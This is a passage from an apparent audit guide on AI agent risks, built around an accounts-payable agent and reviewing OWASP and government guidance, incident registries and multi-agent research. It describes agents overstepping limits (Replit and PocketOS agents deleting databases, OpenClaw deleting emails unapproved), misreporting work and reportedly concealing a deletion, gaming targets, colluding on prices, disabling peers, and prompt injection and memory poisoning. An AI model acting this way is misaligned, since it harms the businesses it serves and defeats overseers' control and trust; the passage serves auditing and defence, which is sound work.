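Outside components bring in text as well as code. The model reads a description of each tool before choosing one, and the tool's output goes into its next input. The tool's vendor controls both. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and attackers publish malicious tools under legitimate-looking names. A trustworthy vendor can also change a component after the company using it has approved it. If the invoice reader passed its security review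 in March and the vendor updated it in June, the review doesn't cover the version in use. The auditor should compare the versions and descriptions in use with those the company approved.

### Memory and long tasks

Because an agent's memory is only stored text, anyone who can get a false statement into it can affect later work. Suppose a supplier's email claims that the company has agreed to pay on receipt. The agent saves this as a note on payment terms, and three weeks later it pays an invoice a month early. By then the email is no longer in the model's input, so someone who looks only at that day's material won't find the reason. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text affected the model's behaviour weeks later.

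Memory can also fail without an attacker. A model can take in only so much text, so the software may replace a long history with a summary. If the summary drops the instruction to hold an invoice until the last four chairs arrive, the agent continues without that instruction. A probe that only plants false notes would miss this. The auditor also needs to give an instruction early in a task, keep the task going until the software summarises the history, and check whether the agent still follows the instruction.

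The more steps a task has, the more likely an agent is to make an error somewhere in it. If each invoice takes eight steps and the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole invoice right about 99.2% of the time (0.999⁸). At 4,000 invoices a month, about 32 would be wrong. With 99% accuracy at each step, about 309 would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects them, and neither is quite true. A later step may catch a mistake when a total doesn't match the purchase order. But one mistake can cause errors in many later invoices. If the agent wrongly records a supplier's price per chair as a price per box, it may use that note for months. Checking only the final payments would show the auditor that something went wrong, but not where it began. The auditor can find the first wrong step in the trace, the record of the agent's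 inputs, steps, tool calls and results.

### Chasing a target and reporting false results

An agent may meet a measurable target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require reboots.

The accounts-payable agent might have a target of settling 95% of invoices within ten days of receipt. It could meet this by sending difficult invoices back and asking suppliers to resubmit them, since each new copy restarts the ten-day period. The reported figure would rise while suppliers waited longer for their money. An auditor can look for this by measuring something that is close to the company's real aim but isn't part of the target, such as the time from a supplier's first submission to payment.

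An agent can also report work that it didn't do. For example, if the delivery lookup times out, the agent may write "delivery confirmed" in the ledger anyway. The model may have produced the sentence that usually comes next, or training may have taught it that people prefer reports of success. The six agencies also warn that some AI systems have shown strategic deception, such as misrepresenting their actions to avoid being shut down.

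An auditor can count an agent's false reports without deciding whether they were intentional, for example by taking 200 of its completion notes and looking in the trace for the tool result that each one depends on. Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. Requiring a delivery note number in each entry may stop careless reports, but a deceptive agent might invent the number, so the ledger software would have to check it against the delivery system.

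### The OWASP Top 10 for agents

Auditors can start from an existing list of mechanisms. OWASP (2025), a non-profit community best known for its list of common security weaknesses in web applications, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed. An expert board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and the European Commission also reviewed it, according to the press release OWASP (2025) issued the next day. Several endorsements in the press release come from companies that sell security products for agents. These companies have an interest in the risks the list highlights, though that doesn't make the list wrong.

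Each entry has a code from ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Auditors should cite the code as well as the name, because the names vary between OWASP's documents. The first entry is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the press release but "Agent Goal Hijack" in the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 use both names.

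The announcement states that the risks are not theoretical and gives an incident or exploit for six of the ten entries. It gives none for identity abuse, messages between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Only one of the six examples involved no attacker. In that case, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database.

### The six agencies' five risk groups

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners appeared on 1 May 2026 and sorts the risks into five groups:

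- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone steals or borrows its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent runs, such as unvetted components, one-off permission checks and poor separation between systems.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts, misread intentions, deception, unforeseen abilities and attacks that steer the agent.
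- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace an action to its source, and also include factual mistakes and tool activity that monitoring doesn't cover.

Each group has a scenario, and the scenarios show how much the groups overlap. In the one for behaviour risks, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. This could equally be classed as a privilege risk, since narrower write access would have prevented the deletion however the model responded to the request.

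### Where the two lists disagree

The table matches each OWASP entry with the closest part of the agencies' guidance. The last three rows list topics from the guidance that have no OWASP entry of their own.

| OWASP entry | What it covers | Closest part of the agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | Behaviour, under malicious exploitation |
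| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | Structural, under tool use, and the firewall scenario under behaviour |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with excessive, inherited or borrowed authority | Privilege |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Hostile or altered components come in from outside | Structural, and design and configuration |
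| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that should never have run | No heading, only warnings about malicious scripts and untrusted code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored text affects later work | No heading; behaviour covers poisoned training data |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Structural, under communication |
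| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected systems | Structural, under orchestration |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent's output is convincing | No heading; deceptive behaviour is closest |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully outside its role | Behaviour, under goal misalignment and deception |
| None | Nobody can establish which component or person caused an error | Accountability |
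| None | The agent gets ordinary facts wrong | Accountability, under accuracy |
| None | An attacker overloads the system until it runs out of resources | Structural, under orchestration |

The agencies use the term "rogue agent" for a compromised agent that spreads false information through a multi-agent system, whereas in OWASP's usage a single agent can go rogue. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's summary of OWASP's entry on rogue agents, explains that an attack may start the problem, but the entry concerns how the agent behaves afterwards. One incident can therefore begin as ASI01 and end as ASI10.

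Overlap like this is common. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) applied the OWASP codes to 451 public records of incidents, vulnerabilities and demonstrated attacks. It assigned 964 codes, more than two per record on average, and 350 records had more than one. An auditor who reported a separate finding for every matching code would roughly double the number of findings.

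It is also unclear how far the OWASP list covers accidents. Sotiropoulos's slides explain most entries through what an attacker does. But TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives ambiguous prompts as one source of tool misuse, and Kumar and colleagues' rule for ASI02 requires only that the agent use a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges. Paying the disputed invoices could count as ASI02 under either of the last two readings, but probably not under the slides' reading. The agencies treat misread intentions as a separate risk.

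Most OWASP entries are mechanisms, and the agencies' groups mix mechanisms with causes, so neither is a list of harms. For example, neither includes "the company pays money it doesn't owe", although Sotiropoulos and the agencies both use payments in their examples. The agencies' accountability group also includes an obstacle to investigation, which can hide any of the other problems. An auditor can still use both documents by first writing down the harms that matter to the company, then checking the lists for ways each could happen. Starting with the OWASP codes would probably produce a security test with few questions about honest mistakes.

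The documents also differ on whether agent security is a new subject. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions, while the agencies want organisations to handle agents within their existing cyber security frameworks. The agencies seem closer to the truth for the accounts-payable agent, since limits on payments and separate control of suppliers' bank details would help against most of the mechanisms described above.

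### Four incidents

#### Replit, July 2025

A company founder was using Replit's coding agent, which could run commands on the company's live database without approval for each one. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent reportedly deleted the database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. The company lost its production data. The agent overreached, and it could do so much damage because the freeze was only an instruction and the agent's permissions still allowed deletion.

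Accounts of what happened next differ. In his slides, Sotiropoulos reports, citing Replit's chief executive, that the agent hid the deletion and lied about it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 incidents, quotes the agent's admission that it had acted "without permission". Both could be right if the agent concealed the deletion and admitted it later. The slides also describe the database as Replit's, while the study says it belonged to the founder's company. OWASP uses the case as its example of a rogue agent, a label that depends partly on the concealment. An auditor would want to see the trace before repeating either version.

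#### EchoLeak, June 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, could read a user's emails and any company data the user had access to. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make it send data out of the company. The attack didn't require the user to click on anything, only to make a request that led Copilot to retrieve the email. It combined prompt injection with Copilot's access to internal data and a way to send that data out.

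Nobody has documented a customer loss from EchoLeak, so Kumar and colleagues record it as a demonstrated capability, even though the title of the paper they cite calls it a "real-world" exploit. For the company with the accounts-payable agent, the case is good evidence that such an attack can work, but not that one has harmed anyone.

#### OpenClaw, 2026

Meta's director of superintelligence safety gave OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, access to her email and told it to wait for her approval, but it deleted emails without asking. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* reports that she attributed this to the agent losing her instruction when it summarised its conversation history.

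If she is right, a memory failure caused the problem and no attacker was involved. This is her own explanation, and confirming it would require the stored summary. Under the insurance proposal, the software would record the user's consent separately from the conversation and check it before each deletion. A company could similarly protect a hold on an invoice by storing it as a field in the payment system.

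#### PocketOS, April 2026

Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus model when the agent deleted three months of customers' data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*). Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, adds that the agent then apologised. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, describes what appears to be the same case, but says that the loss was temporary and blames questionable cloud infrastructure as well as the agent.

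Crane held Cursor and Claude partly responsible, while many people online blamed Crane. Who was at fault matters less to an auditor than the speed of the deletion, which took nine seconds and left no time for anyone to approve it. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* counts 27 incidents of "unchecked authority", its term for high-impact actions that would need a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope if a person took them. The PocketOS incident seems to fit this definition, whatever led the model to delete the data.

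### What incident reports show about frequency

*AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality competition show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers the same event and adds that the agent had access to the production server. Anyone counting articles would count this incident twice. Kumar and colleagues started their registry with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records.

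Even a count without duplicates can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed. Publicity also affects which events get into a registry. Security researchers publish their successful attacks, while companies seldom report that a safeguard worked or that an agent paid an invoice twice.

The registry has 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of them (24%) involved real harm. That percentage is a poor measure of the danger of using an agent, because 242 of the records are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations, and only three of those led to real harm. A single security research site accounts for 75 of the records, none with real harm, and leaving it out raises the share to 31%.

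In the registry, real harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy caused the difference. Most of the records about assistants come from researchers reporting vulnerabilities, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems come from attacks and accidents in real use.

Trends in incident counts have similar problems. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* lists 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Accidents may have become more likely, but companies were probably also running many more agents, and journalists may have become more interested in them.

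Incident reports are more useful for deciding what to test. The registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Some involve physical systems such as robots, but in 38 a generative AI system acted, and 34 of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. All of the test cases involve an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by accident. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, though the finding that attack tests miss accidents does not seem to promote those products.

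Demonstrated attacks and real incidents also differ in the kind of harm they cause. Prompt injections in demonstrations disclosed data more often than they changed systems, but of the 72 incidents in real use in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 32 involved lost data and 10 involved disclosure. An auditor who built a test plan from published attacks would concentrate on leaks and might never check whether the accounts-payable agent can delete the ledger.

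Public reports can't show which safeguards would have helped. In the registry, 390 of the 487 records lack information on how the safeguards performed, and none includes how much access the agent's tools had. Kumar and colleagues also point out that a quotation from a source proves only that someone made a claim.

The company's own records can provide a failure rate. Six wrong payments among a month's 4,000 invoices would be a failure rate of 0.15%. But the figure is reliable only if someone checked all 4,000 invoices or a random sample, because an unnoticed wrong payment looks the same in the ledger as a correct one.

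## Risks when several agents work together

Suppose the company replaces its accounts-payable agent with three. A reader agent copies the supplier, amounts and bank account from each invoice, a matcher compares the invoice with the purchase order and delivery note, and a payer sends the money. An auditor tests each agent separately on its own task, and all three pass.

A fraudster then intercepts an invoice for 40 chairs at 80 euros each, changes the account number and sends it on.

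| Agent | What it does | What it passes on | Where an auditor could see the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Copies the false account number correctly | An invoice record that doesn't show where the number came from | The number differs from the one in the supplier's record |
| Matcher | Confirms that the company ordered and received 40 chairs | The same record, now marked "verified" | The trace contains no lookup of the supplier's bank details |
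| Payer | Sends 3,200 euros, which is under its 5,000-euro limit | A payment confirmation | The company has never paid this supplier at this account |

Each agent did the job that the auditor had approved, but none was assigned to check the account number, so testing the agents separately was unlikely to reveal the gap. Sending one altered invoice through all three would have revealed it.

Groups of agents can also behave worse than their members do alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared groups with individual agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The groups did better on business goals but worse on ethical standards. Agents working on narrow parts of a task dropped constraints that applied to the whole, and other agents failed to correct them.

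### Errors passed on as facts

The reader copied the account number from an invoice, where it was an unverified claim, but the payer received it as part of a "verified" record.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in a chain of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote up and reviewed company accounts. They planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output. A language model without access to the source documents flagged 72% of them at that stage, but only 51% in the final report. A false cost figure is fairly easy to question, but it becomes harder to spot once one agent has turned it into a growth rate and another has written a paragraph explaining the growth.

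Without any checks, 60.7% of the false figures survived to the end. An automatic check of the final report left 58.4%, while the same check at every handover left 16.2%. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the checking tool. However, their final check could only flag errors, while the handover checks also sent corrections to the next agent, so the final check could do little to reduce the number that survived. The share of false figures caught at each handover is better evidence for checking early. It fell from 75% at the first handover to 52% at the second and 11% at the third.

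An agent may also accept a false message that its own evidence contradicts. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave models questions and the evidence needed to answer them, with and without another agent's message. The models answered correctly without the message in 2,667 cases, but answered wrongly in 297 of those cases (11%) when they saw it. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and test. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of the changed answers and found that 77 matched the other agent's specific mistake.

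Telling the model to prioritise its evidence didn't help. Removing every message would also do harm, since accuracy fell by 21 to 25 percentage points when Gong and colleagues removed correct messages. A matcher that can see the supplier's record might therefore still pass on the reader's false account number. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the two numbers and block the payment if they differ.

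### Authority that grows as tasks are handed over

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only has permission to read, and the finance agent makes the payment using its own valid credentials. The payment system can confirm which agent made the request, but it cannot detect that the user never authorised a payment.

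This is the confused deputy problem spread across two agents. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. They also describe an agent that lacks a permission and starts another agent that has it. In a related failure, someone stops a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running. An auditor can test for this by stopping the matcher on a test copy and checking whether the payer continues.

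As one remedy, *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes letting agents reduce the authority they pass on but never expand it. At the company, each invoice could come with permission to pay one supplier up to a set amount, such as 3,200 euros, into the account on record. If four chairs were missing, the matcher could reduce the amount to 2,880 euros, but no agent could raise it or change the account.

An agent whose permissions are broader than its assignment can also interfere with another agent's work, even without an attacker. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) examines this problem in systems where agents divide work on shared infrastructure. For example, if the matcher's account can edit supplier records, the matcher might resolve a mismatch by overwriting the correct bank details that the payer relies on.

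### Conflicting goals and shared resources

Suppose the purchasing department's agent must pay early to get discounts, while the treasury's agent must hold cash until the end of the month. Each could keep reversing the other's changes to payment dates.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and each started with no information about the others. Over four hours they disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's work. Most runs with two older Claude models ended by force or without a settlement, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

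Agents can also exhaust a shared resource without trying to harm each other. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing for places in a job queue sent requests up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

Groups of agents can also underuse a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running the same model completed an average of 6.00 out of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers probably helped by stopping identical agents from all making the same choice. An auditor should therefore look for overloaded systems and also for invoices left waiting while payment capacity goes unused.

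### Failures shared by agents built on one model

A company might add a second agent to check the first. If each misses 1% of altered account numbers, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% will get past both. But two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that forecasting agents running the same model had an average error correlation of 0.679, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. *N* agents with an average error correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent agents, so ten agents with a correlation of 0.679 are equivalent to about 1.4. If the two readers' misses had this same correlation, both would miss an altered number about 0.7% of the time, and the second reader would remove less than a third of the risk.

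Using models from different families helped somewhat, lowering the correlation to 0.396, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely related than those of two weaker models from the same company.

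*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agreement among such agents can be mistaken for reliability. The same applies when an auditor uses an agent to check other agents. A better second check on the account number would use different information, for example by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

### Unclear responsibility: *Aligning AI Teams*

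In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tried to explain why teams of agents behave less safely than single agents. They gave the same task to one agent and to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers. All ran the same model. They tested five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design.

One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The software couldn't meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each untreated patient cost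 $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

The other task was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation. Here too, the goals conflicted.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On the recommender task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task was a good guide to how a team would behave on another.

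Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. The table gives each remedy's gain in safety score over the unaided team, in percentage points, averaged across all five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead alone | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
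| Safety document alone | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |

The most reliable remedy combined the safety lead with the safety document. The lead was a programmer agent assigned to check the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, and the project manager wrote the document before dividing up the work. The lead alone did almost nothing for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions focused on safety. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't close the gap either.

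The proposed explanation for the difference between single agents and teams is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. To measure it, a Claude model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished system, noticed harm or tried to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task and 16% on the recommender task, but the recommender result was not statistically significant.

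Even the 84% doesn't prove causation, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team designs at random but only observed the agents' behaviour. The model reading the records also had each run's final score, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The size of these gaps is weak evidence about deployed systems. Both programming tasks came from earlier work that had already found a gap, both forced a choice between conflicting goals, and all the models came from one developer. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for one model and generally smaller for the others. But the main failure, that nobody tests the finished system, could easily happen at the company. The auditor can check the traces for a test of all three agents together and ask who had the authority to act on the result.

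### One agent for each user: *Worse Together*

The reader, matcher and payer all work for one company. Agents also increasingly meet other people's agents, for example when several departments' agents compete for payments under one daily cap. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) studied this situation using five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. It compared a coordinator, meaning a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

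The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

| Setting | What the users share | Measure of success | Team | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | A budget for using AI models | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
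| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patient seen on time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Personal assistants | A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | |

The causes varied. In research computing, many agents did nothing in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running some other models interfered with each other, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run.

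In the personal assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the relevant request, but the message was in its context at the time of ordering in only 47–67% of cases. At the clinic, more communication sometimes made teams less successful. Opus 5 teams that could share patient notes but not send direct messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could do both.

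No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead helped in research computing, but limiting checkout to a lead made almost no difference to group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed orders with a software rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the orders succeeded, compared with 46% in an ordinary rerun. At the clinic, more specific instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's. Paliskara and colleagues developed these instructions after studying failures in the simulations, so the instructions may work less well in a real clinic.

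A coordinator is also often unrealistic, because it receives every user's request and competing companies wouldn't allow that. The scenarios were also designed to make requests compete, so the percentages shouldn't be used to predict losses in a deployed system. The specific failures are more useful to an auditor. For example, an auditor could give ten test agents urgent invoices that together exceed the daily cap, then check which invoices get paid, which agents stop asking and whether any agent cancels another's payment.

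### How Hammond and colleagues classify the risks

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups fail:

- Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate and produce a worse result than they could have.
- Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting where people want them to compete.

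*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* identifies seven risk factors: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Network effects include errors that spread between agents and failures that similar agents share. Emergent agency means a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has.

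Later work supports much of this. Singh and Pawar's results fit the warning that errors can spread, and Anthropic's rewriting experiment clearly shows conflict. Anthropic also found collusion among groups of three to eight agents selling the same product. The agents agreed on minimum prices when they could talk privately, and matched each other's public prices when they couldn't. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites real incidents in which agents coordinated without permission, but cautions that some details are still unclear.

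The evidence for other risks is weaker. Hammond and colleagues thought miscoordination would probably decline as models improved. In Anthropic's tests, newer models merge more of their shared code, but the most capable model had the largest team gap on the sepsis task. The idea that large groups of simple agents will develop goals of their own remains speculative, as Hammond and colleagues acknowledge.

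The classification helps auditors find scenarios, but it can miss simple gaps in a company's procedures. For example, it lists "accountability diffusion" as an ethical implication, not as one of the seven risk factors, although unclear responsibility may be the first thing to check in the invoice system.

### What to examine at each handover

The auditor can start by tracing a sample of payments back to their original invoices. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend recording every handover between agents. For the invoice system, the auditor should be able to use these records to answer four questions.

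| Question | Reader to matcher | Matcher to payer |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The supplier or employee who submitted the invoice, and how the company confirmed that | The employee who approved the purchase order |
| What authority passed? | Permission to compare this invoice with company records | Permission to pay this supplier, up to this amount, into the account on record |
| What did the sending agent check? | Which details it only copied, and which it compared with another source | The goods, price and bank account, with the source used for each |
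| Who answers for the result? | The employee in charge of supplier records | The head of accounts payable |

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require every agent's authority to be traceable to permission from a person. "The matcher" is an insufficient answer to the first question because, if the trail stops at another agent, the auditor can't tell whether anyone authorised the payment.

The record of checks should distinguish evidence from repetition, as *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) recommends. If the reader, matcher and payer agents all report the same account number, but the matcher and payer got it from the reader, the company has only one source for it. Any entry marked "verified" should therefore include what the agent verified and which record it used.

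The auditor should answer the last question for the whole chain as well as for each agent. Hammond and colleagues note that it can be unclear how to divide liability when several agents contribute to a harm, which matters if the company bought the reader from a vendor and built the payer itself. The auditor should ask each agent's owner separately who checks suppliers' bank details. If each owner names somebody else, the auditor has found the missing check that led to the loss of the 3,200 euros.

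## Choosing what to audit against when no standard is settled

An auditor who reports that nobody at the company checks suppliers' bank accounts should expect to be asked who requires it. In most audits, the answer is a law or a standard. For AI agents, the auditor will find a few legal duties, several general standards that barely cover agents, and guidance about agents that wasn't written for auditors. The auditor has to decide which of these fit the audit and write the remaining criteria.

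### What laws and general standards require now

The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, regulates systems mostly by their use. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and scoring individuals' credit, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Amendments agreed in 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

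Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an agent that could in principle send out 20 million euros a month probably isn't high-risk, while a credit-scoring classifier that only produces a number is high-risk if it scores individuals. The agent does fall under one modest duty. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the agent emails a supplier about four missing chairs, the auditor can check whether the email discloses that software wrote it.

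Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that even for high-risk systems, the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without defining how to assess them. European standards bodies are writing technical specifications, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues expect these to focus on procedures for showing conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI, and companies can be certified against it. Its controls cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessments, data, and information for outsiders. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain, it covers whether a company has a procedure for assessing impacts, not how a model behaves when tested. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its accounts-payable agent pays forged invoices. The certificate would still be some evidence that the company has assigned responsibility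 for its AI systems.

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides an organisation's risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). An auditor can use it to ask whether the company measures its agent's errors, but it sets no maximum error rate for the agent.

NIST has since begun work on agents themselves. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research into agents' security and identity. In early documents, NIST asked for comments on how to secure agents, identify them and authorise their actions. These consultations suggest where requirements may eventually appear, but they don't set criteria an agent can be audited against.

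### How 18 frameworks cover agent risks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared the eight public categories of the Eticas taxonomy with 18 outside frameworks. For each category they recorded the best match that any of its subcategories had in each framework. The results for Agentic AI were:

| Best match | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Close (5) | AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile, the OWASP Top 10 for agents, AIR 2024, IBM's AI Risk Atlas |
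| Weaker (2) | EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None (11) | ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's generative AI profile, the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention, China's TC260 framework, four IEEE standards, MIT's AI Risk Repository, the W3C community's Data Privacy Vocabulary |

The first three frameworks in the top row were written for agents. AIUC-1 is a certification standard, and the Agentic Profile extends NIST's framework to cover autonomy tiers, tool use and chains of delegation. IBM's Atlas is a general catalogue of AI risks with a section on agents.

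Agentic AI has five close matches, one more than Environmental Impact, but none of them is in the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001. Six of the eight categories have close matches in both. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that an audit of an agent against those two documents will be partial, and recommend supplementing them with frameworks written for agents. They say the gap exists because agents came into use in roughly eighteen months, faster than regulators could respond.

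Their text doesn't fully agree with their table. The text names AIUC-1, the Agentic Profile, the OWASP list and IBM's Atlas as the only frameworks with direct coverage, and dates them all to 2025 or later. The table also shows a close match for AIR 2024, a list of 314 risk types drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies. If that match is correct, some regulators or companies were already writing about something close to agent risks by 2024, and the explanation based on timing is slightly too simple. But the match may be weak evidence, because one matching subcategory is enough to produce it.

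The table may also have missed a match between Eticas's Agentic AI category and MIT's repository. It shows none, although the repository has a subject called multi-agent risks and the category has a sub-group on the same topic. Eticas's auditors make these comparisons by hand, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the results tentative.

They also disclose that they work for Eticas, which sells AI audits and so benefits when official rules appear to leave gaps. Their main finding, that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls written specifically for agents, is still easy to check because the standard is published.

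### Four responses to immature methods

Regulators and standard-setters have responded to the lack of settled methods in quite different ways.

#### US bank regulators: leave agents out, then guide examiners

In April 2026 three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of relying on faulty quantitative models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The previous guidance lasted 15 years, so there was a case for leaving out technology that might look different within a year.

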